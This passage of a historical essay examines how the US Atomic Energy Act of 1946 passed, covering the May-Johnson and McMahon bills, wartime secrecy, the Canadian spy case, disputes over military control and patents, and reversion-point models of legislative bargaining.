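Royall and Marbury could not consult lawyers elsewhere in the government until after Hiroshima. The War Department sent the draft to Truman in August, and he circulated it to the agencies concerned. Only the State Department objected, because it was still working on an international agreement. The draft became the May-Johnson bill of 3 October, and May's committee held its hearing six days later.

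### What the head start was worth

Secrecy made this early start possible. Before the war, physicists had published freely on fission and the press had speculated about it. From 1943 the Office of Censorship asked newspapers to avoid the subject, and most complied. The scientists who understood fission best had taken secrecy oaths. For about three years, the people who might have founded companies, formed associations or lobbied their representatives either knew nothing about the work or could not discuss it. In the autumn of 1945 neither party had a settled position on atomic energy, and the only complete bill came from the War Department.

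The government also controlled most of the information about the bomb project. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it published Smyth's official account, which became the starting point for almost everyone outside the project. In *A tale of openness and secrecy*, Wellerstein (2012) notes that the report barely mentioned the chemistry of plutonium, which had been central to the wartime work. A legislator who wanted to know more had to ask the scientists or the Army, which wanted its own bill to pass.

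Many scientists resented the secrecy before they could have read the War Department's bill. On 2 July 1945, the physicist Edward Teller wrote to Leo Szilard that lifting the secrecy around the broad issues of their work was the only cause in which he felt entitled to act. When Truman asked for a law in October, scientists who had spent years under Groves's security rules saw a bill that had been prepared without them and that threatened them with up to ten years in prison for security breaches. The Department of Energy writes that scientists at Oak Ridge wanted the free exchange of information to resume now that the war was over, and their campaign helped to defeat the bill.

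The scientists were objecting to much the same things that Bush and Conant had questioned during the secret review in July. The review had not fixed these weaknesses, and Bush and Conant could not speak for the thousands of scientists who had never seen the draft. Both men testified for the bill anyway. Royall's prediction about Congress also proved wrong, since the military's role became the easiest part of the bill to attack. If the War Department had been able to show the draft to more people that summer, it might have discovered this before committing itself.

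The executive's early work saved little time. Congress started again with McMahon's bill, and Truman signed it more than a year after the Interim Committee had reviewed a full draft of the executive's bill. Some of the delay arose because the subject was new, and senators would have had to learn it in any case. But government secrecy kept them from learning it until after the war, when the laboratories were losing staff.

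### From dissemination to control

The McMahon bill was at first fairly liberal on scientific information, and its Section 10 was called "Dissemination of Information". Groves opposed the bill because he thought it too weak on security and because it would move control from the military to civilians.

On 16 February 1946, while McMahon's committee was still at work, news broke of a spy case in Canada. Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected the previous September with evidence of Soviet spying, and the authorities arrested 22 people. McMahon called a closed session with Groves, Secretary of State James Byrnes and J. Edgar Hoover, director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). Groves told the senators about Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had given Soviet agents information on the project.

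The more conservative senators then rewrote Section 10 and renamed it "Control of Information". Congress still told the Commission to permit and encourage the spread of scientific information, because science depends on the exchange of ideas and criticism, but this was now the second of two principles. The first barred any exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards existed. Both principles came under a general duty to control Restricted Data for the sake of national security.

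Some of the penalties were harsher than those that had alarmed scientists in the May-Johnson bill. Someone who disclosed Restricted Data with reason to believe that it would harm the United States or help a foreign nation faced up to ten years in prison. Someone who intended either result faced up to twenty years, and the Act allowed the death penalty in the gravest cases. As a safeguard, only the attorney general could order a prosecution. Contractors and licensees also had to agree in writing not to let anyone see Restricted Data until the FBI had investigated the person's character, associations and loyalty and the Commission had approved their access. The Act made a temporary exception for people who already had access under the Manhattan Project.

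By August the scientists had lost much of the argument about information, though they had won the one about military members on the commission. The timing suggests that the spy case was largely responsible. It probably had such an effect because officials had always presented the bomb as a secret that the United States possessed and could lose. Many scientists disagreed, arguing that Soviet physicists could work out the physics for themselves.

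### The Pennsylvania physicists

Many people at the time read the Act's definition of Restricted Data as including work done outside government, because Congress had written "all data" without specifying who must have produced them. Wellerstein considers the law vague on this point, and his main example began before the Act passed.

In the autumn of 1945, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania set out to show how much about the bomb they could work out from public information. They had worked on radar during the war and never on the Manhattan Project, so its secrecy obligations didn't bind them. Each gave seminars on part of the subject, using Smyth's report and research published before the war. They turned their notes into a book, *Nuclear Fission and Atomic Energy*, and sent it to the publisher McGraw-Hill in early 1946. The publisher's reviewers warned that the Army would probably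 consider some of it secret. The physicists held a press conference against censorship but agreed to let the War Department look at the manuscript.

The book went to the Manhattan Project's new Declassification Office. Groves had asked for a declassification system in the autumn of 1945, when it became clear that Congress would not pass a law soon. The office was meant to clear papers by the project's own scientists and had never handled an outsider's work. Chapter 11 of the book described implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb, which the government did not declassify until 1951. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, immediately saw that telling the authors which sentences to cut would confirm that those sentences were right. He urged the War Department to say only that the book did not involve the project's work.

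Groves insisted on removing the section on bomb design. In July 1946, the month the House passed the McMahon bill, one of his officials went to Philadelphia twice and accused the writers, a group led by William Stephens, of having seen secret reports. Stephens replied that "implosion" was in the dictionary. The group dropped the section after the official offered a letter of approval if they did and a letter of objection to their publisher if they did not.

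At this stage the War Department relied on persuasion. Once the Act took effect in January 1947, officials began to worry about criminal liability, including their own. William Parsons, a naval officer who had worked at Los Alamos, came across the old draft and warned that the AEC's commissioners might break the law by allowing its publication. The Commission also had to consider the 30 or 40 copies the authors had already sent out, since each might now contain Restricted Data. An FBI agent asked Stephens to list the recipients from memory. In February 1948 the Commission refused to approve the book. It appeared late that year without the disputed section, and few people noticed. One of its authors, who had been a graduate student at the time, then had to answer for his part in it at a security hearing.

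Nobody went to prison, and the authors had weakened their position by asking for an opinion. But Congress had created a power over private ideas without clearly saying it meant to, and the courts did not examine that power until 1979. The wartime rules had applied mainly to people who worked for the government or its contractors, while under the broad reading of the Act, secrecy depended on the subject, regardless of who wrote about it.

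### The agreement Congress had not seen

The senators who wrote the Atomic Energy Act had not seen the Quebec Agreement, in which Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, set the terms of their atomic partnership in 1943. It was an executive agreement, which a president can make without the Senate's consent. Britain and Canada had contributed scientists and technology to the Manhattan Project and expected to share in the results. A second agreement, made at Hyde Park in 1944, extended cooperation into the postwar period, but Roosevelt's copy was lost among his papers, and American officials were puzzled when the British referred to it.

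Some of the people who drafted the first bill in secret knew about the partnership with Britain and could take it into account, unlike the legislators who replaced their bill. At the July 1945 meeting, the Interim Committee agreed that the new commission should be able to take over American interests in existing international agreements, including the trust that bought uranium jointly with Britain.

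The Act made no exception for Britain or Canada. British officials and scientists resented this, and Britain went on to build its own bomb. McMahon told Churchill in 1952, referring to the secret Quebec Agreement of 1943, "If we had seen this Agreement, there would have been no McMahon Act." The United States and Britain did not resume sharing nuclear research until Congress amended the law in 1958.

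McMahon's claim is hard to believe if taken literally. Congress would still have needed a law for the plants, and its reasons for wanting federal control had nothing to do with Britain. McMahon was also speaking six years later, to the man whose agreement Congress had overridden. A narrower version of his claim is more plausible. The House amendment against sharing industrial information with other nations passed by only five votes, so it would have failed if three members had changed sides. Some might have done so if they had known that a president had already made promises to an ally. Others might have become more hostile, because Nunn May was British and members of Congress disliked learning of secret commitments. The conference committee would still have had to settle the final wording, but it too would have known about the agreement.

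### Did secrecy help the law to pass?

Wartime secrecy probably sped the Act's passage a little, mainly by keeping outside investors and rival companies from acquiring a stake before Congress acted. This effect is hard to separate from that of federal ownership. The Army was buying almost all the available uranium and only the government was paying for bomb plants, so a private industry would have struggled to form during the war even if everyone had known about the project. Secrecy also did not keep out the companies with the best chance of entering the business later. DuPont, General Electric and Union Carbide all worked on the project, and any of them could have lobbied Congress after the war.

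Secrecy affected the law's content much more than the speed of its passage. Officials had treated knowledge of the bomb as a national possession, so the spy case looked like a theft that Congress had to prevent from happening again. The senators responded by creating the Restricted Data category and setting severe penalties. The executive branch had also hidden its agreement with Britain, so the senators applied the new restrictions to a wartime partner without knowing what the United States had promised it. If the project had been more open, Congress might have passed a law on ownership about as quickly, but it would have had less reason to make the law so strict about information.

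## Who fought over the bill, and over which parts?

When the House passed the McMahon bill on 20 July 1946, it sent the Senate 71 amendments, and a conference committee had to settle each one. According to the Congressional Record (1946) for 26 July, the House negotiators gave up 24 amendments, the Senate's accepted 35 unchanged, and the two sides rewrote the other 12. Many were clerical, but others changed who would run the field, who could hold patents in it and who could be executed for betraying its secrets. In these amendments, the House did not dispute that the government should own all fissionable material or try to keep the Army's plants from going to the new commission. Its only change to the transfer was to strike out a clause that would also have moved the Manhattan Project's unspent money.

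### The scientists against the War Department's bill

The longest fight was over the Army's role, and it began with the May-Johnson bill. Even the War Department's July 1945 draft gave officers only four of the nine seats on the commission, so civilians would have had a majority. People often describe the bill as a plan for military control, but that is too simple.

Critics were more worried about who would run things day to day. The commissioners would serve part-time, leaving much of the practical power to a full-time administrator and his deputy. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, both posts were meant for civilians, but the president could appoint military officers to them if he declared a security threat.

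May at first held only one day of hearings, on 9 October 1945, with witnesses close to the War Department. Groves and Vannevar Bush both supported the bill. Leo Szilard, Edward Condon and Harold Urey, all scientists from the project, called the one-day limit a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion". They and their colleagues went to Washington, met members of Congress and set up the Federation of Atomic Scientists in a small office with one secretary. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions, supported them. May gave way and added a second day of hearings on 18 October.

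Szilard brought a petition from scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge, who argued that the bill told the commission to promote science and the general welfare but provided no way to enforce this. They added that neither the commission nor its administrator would answer to the president or anyone else, and that security rules could hide their decisions from potential critics. Herbert Anderson, a Chicago physicist who testified with Szilard, shared his fear that strict security rules would keep young scientists out of the field.

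The scientists were complaining about power and secrecy, not defending private ownership. Many of them went on to support the McMahon bill, which also created a government monopoly. They also disagreed among themselves. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, at first saw no pressing problem with the War Department's bill.

The bill's opponents won over the president partly through his own staff. John Snyder, who directed the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, gave Truman an analysis of the bill's faults, including its neglect of research on peaceful uses. Truman withdrew his support. The Senate's special committee, with Condon as its adviser, spent most of November and December learning the physics.

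The House never voted on the May-Johnson bill, although the National WWII Museum writes that it "sailed through the House". May explained what had happened in a speech on 17 July 1946 (Congressional Record, 1946). Kenneth Royall, one of the bill's two drafters, had spent two weeks in the committee room helping to revise it, and the committee had reported it on 8 November 1945. Eight months later it was still waiting on the House calendar. By then May was keen to disown the bill, and he told members that it was not really his or Johnson's because the War Department had written it.

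He also read out Robert Patterson's opening statement from the first hearing. Patterson had said that industrialists prominent in the bomb project had assisted the Interim Committee, which prepared the bill. The wartime contractors, unlike most of the project's scientists, therefore had a chance to influence the first bill before Congress saw it.

### How the Army lost its seat

McMahon proposed a commission of five full-time civilians. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes the first version of his bill as representing the views of the Manhattan Project's scientists. That version gave the Army so little say over atomic weapons that Groves objected strongly.

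Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican on the special committee, first insisted that the armed forces have a place on the commission. He settled for less after the committee heard 110 witnesses over five months. His amendment created the Military Liaison Committee, whose officers could attend the commission's meetings and learn everything that went on there. The Army could also appeal to the president, but it had no vote. With that amendment, the special committee supported the bill unanimously.

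The House was less satisfied with the bill. The House Military Affairs Committee's *Atomic energy* (1946) records hearings on the McMahon bill held from 11 to 26 June. May, who chaired the committee, complained that newspapers and radio commentators accused him of obstructing the bill, although he had proposed three times that the committee send it to the floor unamended. Dewey Short of Missouri, who controlled the other side's time in the debate, called the same accusation against himself "a dirty lie".

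On the floor, the House voted to require at least one military officer on the commission and to let up to two serve without resigning from the military. It also voted to require that an officer direct the Division of Military Application, which would make the bombs.

The Senate's negotiators accepted an officer as director but refused to have one on the commission. TIME reported that the senators, led by Vandenberg, held to their principles and the House backed down. But Ewing Thomason, a Texas Democrat who presented the agreement to the House, said that three of the House's own negotiators had opposed a military commissioner. He argued that an officer should no more sit on a policy-making commission than a general should be secretary of war.

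Thomason had also asked the Army, sending the report to General Dwight Eisenhower, its chief of staff, on the morning of the debate. About two hours later Eisenhower telephoned to say that the Army did not want a seat on the commission and that Vandenberg's amendment entirely satisfied the War Department.

The department was also content because two more House amendments survived in conference. One let the president order the commission to deliver fissionable material to the armed forces, and the other let him direct it to authorise them to make atomic weapons themselves. Groves had wanted much more, but by July 1946 the House was defending a seat that the Army's own chief of staff did not want. May and Johnson, the sponsors of the bill that had failed, both signed the conference report.

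### What Section 11 did to patents

The bill's patent provisions conflicted with private property more directly than any other part of it. The government normally publishes the description of an invention when it grants a patent, which would have been absurd for a bomb or a plutonium plant. Secret patents would not have worked either, because the parties to a lawsuit could not sensibly argue over a document they weren't allowed to read.

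The U.S. Congress, in the *Act of August 1, 1946, Public Law No. 585* (1946), therefore sorted inventions by their use:

- If an invention was useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, nobody could patent it. Congress revoked any existing patent and promised the owner just compensation.
- If it also had other uses, the patent remained valid for those. A company with a patent on a vacuum pump could still enforce it against an oil refinery, but not against a plant separating uranium.
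- If someone used an invention in atomic research, the patent gave its owner no rights over that use. A university could build a patented cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles, for its own nuclear experiments without asking the patent holder.
- If an invention was essential to peaceful uses of atomic energy, its owner could keep the patent but might have to share it.

The last rule created compulsory licences. Suppose one company held the patent on an essential part of a small reactor for driving ships, and the commission had licensed another company to build such reactors. The commission could declare the patent "affected with the public interest" if licensing it was necessary to carry out the purposes of the Act. The second company could then use the invention without the first one's permission, and no court could order it to stop. It had to pay a reasonable royalty, which the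 commission would set if the two companies could not agree.

A board of commission employees would consider claims for compensation and royalties. It had to weigh how new, useful and important an invention was and how much federal money had gone into it, and it could also consider what the owner had spent. Owners who disagreed with a royalty or an award could appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington. Anyone who invented something useful for atomic weapons or making fissionable material had to report it to the commission within sixty days, unless he had applied for a patent by then.

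James Newman and Byron Miller defended the section in *Patents and Atomic Energy* as "painstakingly fair and even generous". Both had reason to defend it, since Newman had been counsel to McMahon's committee and Miller had worked on the bill as a lawyer in Snyder's office. But their explanation of what inventors lost is convincing. Under the rest of the Act, nobody could make a plutonium reactor or a bomb without the commission's permission, and the government would be the only customer. An inventor who lost a patent on such a device therefore lost little he could have used, provided he received fair compensation.

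They also admitted a mistake. The drafters had wanted to make medical uses of atomic energy as free as possible, so they exempted those uses from the licensing rules. But only companies with an industrial licence could benefit from compulsory licensing. An inventor could therefore patent an atomic device for treating cancer and charge whatever patients would pay, unless the commission took over the patent.

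### The House rewrites the section

The bill's compulsory licensing section drew the fiercest attacks. Britain had allowed compulsory licensing since 1883, and reformers had repeatedly proposed it in the United States over the previous fifty years, against bitter opposition from patent holders. The section came from a Senate committee of eleven members, but Newman and Miller report that a former assistant commissioner of patents told the House Military Affairs Committee that it was copied from the Soviet constitution.

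Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog, names the American Bar Association, the National Association of Manufacturers and the House's own patent committee among the objectors. The first two had interests far beyond atomic energy. The government already held most of the important wartime inventions, and few companies had atomic patents to lose. Most manufacturers were more likely worried that Congress would accept compulsory licensing in one industry and then extend it to others. The Newman and Miller article attributes the outrage to people who used patents to gain monopolies. That explains why the opposition was so large when so little atomic property was at stake, but it is too sweeping, since a patent lawyer could sincerely object to a system in which one agency granted licences, set royalties and judged claims against itself.

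The House replaced the whole patent section with a text by Fritz Lanham, a Texas Democrat and a senior member of its patent committee. Lanham's version did not ban or revoke atomic patents, and it had no compulsory licences. The commission could buy rights in an invention, or take them if the invention affected national defence. Once defence no longer required the government to hold the rights, they would go back to the owner, and the government would keep only a licence. Inventors who offered an invention to the government and later received a patent could sue for payment. The duty to report inventions would cover only those designed or specially adapted for weapons.

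Lanham's text protected patent holders but weakened secrecy, because it might have required the Patent Office to publish the design of a machine for making plutonium. The House was tightening secrecy elsewhere in the same bill. It had voted for penalties ranging from ten years in prison to death for people who passed on restricted information to harm the United States or help another country. It had also removed a promise to share industrial information with other nations once effective safeguards existed. Charles Elston, an Ohio Republican, had attacked that provision as an advance promise to give away industrial secrets.

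In conference, Eugene Millikin, a Colorado Republican, defended the Senate's text for ninety minutes. According to Miller's *A Law Is Passed* (1948), quoted in Atomic Insights, he had studied the House's objections and concluded that only the Senate's section would both keep the secrets and serve the public in a field that taxpayers had paid for. The House conferees gave up Lanham's amendment entirely.

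The blog suggests a different motive. Millikin had been president of an oil company and had a share in oil-shale claims, so he might have gained if atomic power developed slowly. But it concedes that no opponent accused him of this at the time, and he was defending a section that his whole committee had approved, so his holdings don't show why he spoke.

Thomason gave the House much the same reasons in public. He said he disliked having the government in private business and respected the patent laws. But the government had spent $3 billion on atomic energy, by his figure, and he told members: "It belongs to Uncle Sam. It is in its very nature a monopoly." He saw no point in taking over all fissionable material while leaving private owners with patents on how to process it. Another member asked whether the conferees had accepted harm to patents rather than risk the secret of the bomb. Thomason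 said that was exactly right, and that Congress might be able to lift the restrictions later.

After winning in the full House, the defenders of patents lost in the ten-member conference committee. Lanham was not a conferee, and Thomason thought that all but perhaps one of the conferees agreed the government needed a monopoly for the time being. J. Parnell Thomas, a New Jersey Republican, was the only one who refused to sign the committee's report.

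### Ore, licences and equipment

The smaller economic clauses drew less controversy, and private owners fared better under some of them. The table compares the House and Senate texts with the final act.

| Subject | Senate | House | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium and thorium on public land | Reserved for the government, except where private rights existed or were developing | Reserved, subject to valid existing claims | Reserved, subject to valid existing claims, rights or privileges |
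| Claims on public land by people or companies from the bomb project | No benefit from any claim made after they joined the project | Allowed if the commission agreed | Barred only for new claims on land where they had learned of the ore from confidential official information |
| Length of industrial licences | At most one year | At least one year | Any period the commission specified, revocable at any time |
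| Appeals against refusal of a licence or material | To a board that the commission appointed | No such board, but court review under the new Administrative Procedure Act | As in the House text |
| Definition of equipment for producing fissionable material | Any device capable of producing it | Only devices specially suited to producing it | As in the Senate text |

Ore producers still needed a federal licence to transfer or export ore once they had mined it, and the House added a rule that the commission must refuse a licence if it thought a sale would endanger national security. But miners with valid claims on public land kept those claims.

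The second row mattered more to the wartime contractors. Under the Senate's text, a company that had worked on the bomb could not profit from any claim it had staked on public land since joining the project. The conferees limited this ban to claims staked after the Act took effect, on land where the company had learned of the ore through confidential official information. So a company that had used such information to stake a claim during the war could keep it. This could have helped a company like Union Carbide, which mined uranium through a subsidiary and ran a plant at Oak Ridge. The conferees did not record who had asked for the change.

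Removing the one-year limit on licences helped industry, since a company is unlikely to build a power station on a licence that expires after a year. But the commission could still revoke a licence whenever it liked, under procedures it set itself. The House failed to get its narrower definition of equipment. That definition would have kept more general-purpose machinery in private hands, since a device can be capable of producing fissionable material without being designed for it.

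Thomason told the House that the Senate had given way on almost everything except patents and the military seat, which was fair as a count of amendments. But *The Manhattan Project* states that the conference removed most of the substantive amendments. Both descriptions are partly right. The conferees rejected the two House amendments that would have changed the bill most, but they kept much of what the House wanted on secrecy, including the death penalty and the FBI investigations of staff, though they softened both.

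### The 79 votes against

The 79 House members who voted against the bill did so after the House had put an officer on the commission and replaced the Senate's patent section with Lanham's. Those changes were meant to satisfy the Army's supporters and patent holders, so the no votes aren't clear evidence of support for either. Some opponents may have thought the bill still gave the government or its civilian officials too much power, and others may have preferred the Senate's original text. The vote on final passage doesn't show how many members held each view.

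The two sides didn't divide neatly by party either. The House's patent text came from Lanham, a Democrat, and Vandenberg and Millikin, the senators who did most to defeat the House's two main amendments, were Republicans. Thomason, a Democrat, supported them. Thomas, the conferee who refused to sign, was a Republican, but so was Charles Clason of Massachusetts, who signed.

Some of those who complained did not oppose the bill. When debate opened on 17 July, Clare Boothe Luce, a Connecticut Republican on the Military Affairs Committee, asked for two extra hours. John McCormack, the Democratic majority leader, answered that most members already knew how they would vote. Luce replied that they must know more than the committee did, because its members had studied the matter for six months and were still confused. She got one extra hour, which brought general debate to five hours.

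### Did opposition follow property?

The transfer of plants and materials met little opposition, as we would expect if the absence of private stakeholders made the law easy to pass. But the dispute over who would control them afterwards defeated one bill and shaped the next, even though no company's income depended on the outcome. The Army and the scientists both had a great deal to lose, although neither owned anything that Congress was taking. The Army had built an organisation and wanted to keep its say over the weapons. The scientists wanted to publish, to work without military supervision and to influence what became of their invention.

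The fight over patents was similarly intense. When Thomason presented the conference report, Leslie Arends, an Illinois Republican, named the military seat and the patent section as the two major provisions on which the House had given way. Newman and Miller thought the patent fight was the most bitter of all, though they had helped write the bill and were writing specifically about patents. The dispute over military control lasted longer, involved more of the public and delayed the law more. The stronger version of the prediction therefore fails, because military control, the hardest part of the law to settle, was not about private property.

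The milder prediction is more accurate. Among the economic clauses, opposition was strongest on patents, weaker on ore and licences, and almost absent on the transfer. But opposition also depended on companies' interests outside atomic energy, not only on what they owned within it. Manufacturers with no atomic business had reason to fight a rule that Congress might later apply to them.

Private interests organised and persuaded the House, but they lost in conference. Federal ownership and secrecy gave supporters of the Senate's version the arguments that won: the public had already paid for atomic energy, and publishing patents would reveal how to build the bomb. But ownership and secrecy had not prevented a fight over private property, so it is not quite right to say that Congress passed the law easily because nobody had a private stake.

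## Was public ownership the cause, or was it something else?

Congress moved the bomb plants from the Army to the new commission with hardly any argument, but that doesn't prove federal ownership made the law easy to pass. Most members might have wanted a government monopoly even if DuPont had owned Hanford. Federal ownership could have helped because it left few owners to compensate and few companies with a reason to organise against the bill, and because the government would keep much of its control even if the bill failed.

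### Money and organised opposition

The Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. If companies had built the bomb plants with their own money, a Congress that wanted to own them might have had to pay something like the $2 billion the project had cost by August 1945, and the courts could have spent years deciding the price. (A Congress that wanted to own today's AI companies would face the same problem.) But Congress had already paid for the plants through wartime appropriations whose purpose few members knew.

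This explains why Congress could afford to choose ownership. It explains less well why Congress acted quickly, because if the plants had been privately owned, Congress could have passed a law to license them instead. Such a law would have left the plants with their owners and cost the Treasury little.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why some groups lobby and others don't. Someone who campaigns for a benefit that everybody will share spends his own time and money but receives only a small part of the benefit, so he is tempted to leave the work to others. In a small group, one member's share may be large enough to justify the effort. Suppose a law would cost three companies $100 million each and give 140 million people $3 each. The companies will probably organise and most of the public won't, even though the public would gain $420 million in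 total.

No company in 1946 was in the position of those three. Truman had said in *Statement Announcing the Use of the Atomic Bomb on Hiroshima* that atomic energy could not yet compete commercially with coal, oil or falling water, and that a long period of research had to come first. Coal, oil and electricity firms might have feared atomic power as a competitor or hoped to own it, but an electricity company had little reason to spend money that year lobbying over reactors it could not yet build at a profit.

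The scientists fit Olson's argument less well. Thousands of them stood to benefit from civilian control and freer publication whether or not they helped to win them, yet they organised within weeks. It probably helped that they already worked together at a few sites. The manufacturers and lawyers who attacked the patent section could organise more easily because their associations already existed. Olson thought that large groups often lobby through organisations that people have joined for other reasons. The lack of an atomic industry therefore removed one likely source of opposition, but existing groups could still lobby.

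### What happens if a bill fails

A legislator who dislikes a bill may still vote for it if he expects something worse without it. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, apply this idea to local school budgets. An official proposes a budget, and the voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a level fixed in advance by law. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, call this level the reversion point.

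Suppose a voter wants the schools to spend $6 million and likes a budget less the further it is from that figure. If rejecting a proposed budget leaves the schools with $5 million, she will accept anything up to $7 million. If rejecting it leaves them with $1 million, she will accept anything up to $11 million. An official who wants the largest possible budget can use the threat of this fallback to get her to approve more than she wants, and Romer and Rosenthal write that "the worse the status quo, the greater this threat."

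Experience in Oregon supports them. Before 1987, school districts there often had a reversion point of zero or close to it. From 1987 to 1990, a district whose voters rejected its budget could still spend at least as many dollars as the year before. In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this guarantee sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the consequences of rejection.

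In Congress, several people can each preserve the status quo. Krehbiel argues in *Pivotal Politics* (1998) that the decisive vote on a bill is the one that ends a filibuster, in which senators block a bill by prolonging debate, or the one that overrides a president's veto. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the order of moves in his model. The median legislator, who has equal numbers of colleagues on either side, proposes a bill or accepts the status quo. A senator whose vote can end debate then decides whether the bill goes forward. The president signs or vetoes it, and Congress can try to override a veto.

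A simpler example that combines the two ideas uses a scale of federal control from 0 (none) to 10 (full ownership). A bill needs the votes of three legislators, who prefer 2, 6 and 8. Each votes for the bill if it is closer to his preferred position than the reversion point is. The numbers are illustrative and don't measure anyone's views in 1946.

| Legislator's position | Bills he accepts if the reversion point is 9 | Bills he accepts if the reversion point is 1 |
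|---|---|---|
| 2 | Anything below 9 | Between 1 and 3 |
| 6 | Between 3 and 9 | Anything above 1 |
| 8 | Between 7 and 9 | Anything above 1 |
| Bills that all three accept | Between 7 and 9 | Between 1 and 3 |

With a reversion point of 9, the legislator at 8 is the hardest to satisfy. He is only one point away from what he gets if the bill fails, so he rejects any bill more than one point away from him. With a reversion point of 1, the legislator at 2 is in the same position. If the legislator at 6 writes the bill, he can get a law just above 7 in the first case and just below 3 in the second. The same three people produce extensive federal control or very little, depending on the reversion point. If it is 5, they pass nothing, because the legislator at 2 rejects any increase and the legislator at 8 rejects any reduction.

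If Congress was in this position in 1946, defeating the McMahon bill would have left the plants with the Army, so members who disliked government monopoly could not have gotten private atomic energy that way.

However, the example only works if at least one legislator whose vote is needed wants little federal control. If the three legislators preferred 7, 8 and 9, they would accept every bill above 1 even with a reversion point of 1, and it would hardly matter who owned the plants beforehand. The Congress of 1946 may have been closer to this, since even the House did not change federal ownership of fissionable material.

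Ownership could still have influenced what members wanted. Thomason, for example, defended the monopoly partly because the public had paid for it. A member who reasoned this way might have preferred 8 for plants that taxpayers had built and 3 for plants that DuPont had built.

### Who would have kept the plants?

The claim that atomic energy would have stayed under federal control without a new law needs checking, because the government was winding down its war powers and selling its war plants.

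During the war, presidents had moved work between agencies under the First War Powers Act. These powers would end six months after the war did, or earlier if Congress or the president chose (U.S. Code, *First War Powers Act, 1941*, 2011). On 6 September 1945, in a message to Congress on the return to peace, Truman warned that when these powers ended, the government would automatically return to its earlier arrangement, causing "great confusion and chaos" (Truman Library, 1945). The surrender of Germany and Japan had not legally ended the war, so the six months had not begun. Truman asked Congress not to declare the war over, and said that the time had not yet come for him to do so either.

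Most of the Second War Powers Act, which supported federal controls on scarce materials, was due to expire sooner, on 31 December 1945, and Truman asked Congress to extend it. If these laws had lapsed, the government would have found it harder to run its wartime agencies and ration materials, but it would still have owned Hanford and Oak Ridge.

The government could have sold its atomic plants. In the same message, Truman listed the sale of plants and surplus property among the ways the government was helping private enterprise to start again. One aim of the Surplus Property Act (U.S. Congress, 1944) was to give "maximum aid" to restoring an economy of "free independent private enterprise". The Act's definition of property exempted battleships and submarines by name, but not atomic plants.

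But property became surplus only when the agency that owned it decided it no longer needed it. The board in charge of disposals had to report to Congress any agency it suspected of holding on to surplus. Other federal agencies had priority over private buyers, and until peace was concluded the needs of the armed forces came first. The War Department was using Hanford to make plutonium for bombs and was very unlikely to call it surplus. Without a new law, the plants would probably have stayed with the Army for as long as Congress paid to run them.

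A reversion point of about 9 is reasonable for existing plants, but it was much lower for anything a private company might build later. Once wartime controls ended, a company with enough money could have bought ore and tried to make its own fissionable material. In his October message (Truman Library text), Truman asked Congress to make it unlawful to produce or use such materials except on the commission's conditions. He probably wouldn't have asked if he had thought the government already had that power in peacetime.

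Federal ownership in 1945 explains why it was easy to give the commission the existing material, but it explains much less about why Congress also claimed material that nobody had made yet. In the example, legislators at 2, 6 and 8 who started from 1 would never have gone above 3. Congress went to about 10, so the members whose votes it needed must have wanted more federal control than the legislators in the example, or had some other reason to accept it.

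One such reason was the state of the project. Legislators in the example care only about how much control the government has, but those in 1946 also had to consider that scientists were leaving Los Alamos and reactors were wearing out while Congress debated. Suppose this makes passing no law worse for each legislator, by as much as moving the outcome another 2 points away from his position. With a reversion point of 9, the legislator at 8 will now accept a bill up to 3 points from his position instead of 1, and all three will pass anything between 5 and 10, including full ownership, which they would have rejected before. With a reversion point of 1, the upper limit rises only from 3 to 5.

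The project's decline therefore made Congress more likely to pass some law, and allowed Congress to extend the control the government already had. The pressure to act came partly from public ownership. If DuPont had owned Hanford and expected to profit from it, the company would have had its own reasons to keep the staff and repair the reactors, and Congress could have waited longer.

### Alarm and presidential pressure

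The destruction of Hiroshima led Congress to take up atomic energy by early September, well before Truman sent his proposals. McMahon introduced his first bill, which banned private exploitation, before any scientist or general had testified, and the Evening Post reported that Arthur Vandenberg wanted six senators and six representatives to investigate the bomb. The simplest explanation for this early start is alarm, and people would have been alarmed whoever owned the plants.

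The public reaction to the bomb doesn't explain the next eleven months as well. Fear of the bomb didn't help members of Congress decide whether to trust generals or civilians, and it made the public more interested in what the scientists thought. The National WWII Museum quotes a description of the scientists as "men of limitless capacity". They used this prestige to help defeat the War Department's bill, and Congress then had to start again. So the public reaction probably sped up the first bill and then delayed the final law.

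On the day the Hiroshima bombing was announced, Truman promised to ask Congress for a commission, and he followed up with his message in October and his letter in February. A president can put a subject on the agenda, but this Congress often ignored Truman. In his September message he had also asked for a higher minimum wage, a full-employment law, and a permanent version of the Fair Employment Practice Committee, which had dealt with discrimination in hiring during the war. Congress passed a weakened employment law in February 1946 and did not raise the minimum wage until 1949. Senators filibustered the fair employment bill early in 1946, and the committee closed that year.

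Truman was asking the same legislators for the other bills too, so his support can't explain why the atomic bill fared differently. Employers had reason to resist a higher minimum wage, which fits Olson's argument about organised groups that stand to lose. The fair employment bill fits less well, because its opponents were defending racial discrimination more than any company's property.

Truman's proposals also changed in a way that government ownership cannot explain. In October he wanted the commission to set conditions on the production of atomic materials, license its property to others, and interfere as little as possible with private enterprise, which left room for private producers. In his February letter to McMahon, also in the Truman Library, he insisted that the government be "the exclusive owner and producer" of fissionable material, and he based his case on danger rather than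 on what the government already owned. The government owned the same plants on both dates. Truman said that in the meantime he had studied the problem further and learned from technical information and public opinion at the Senate hearings.

### The New Deal and the spy case

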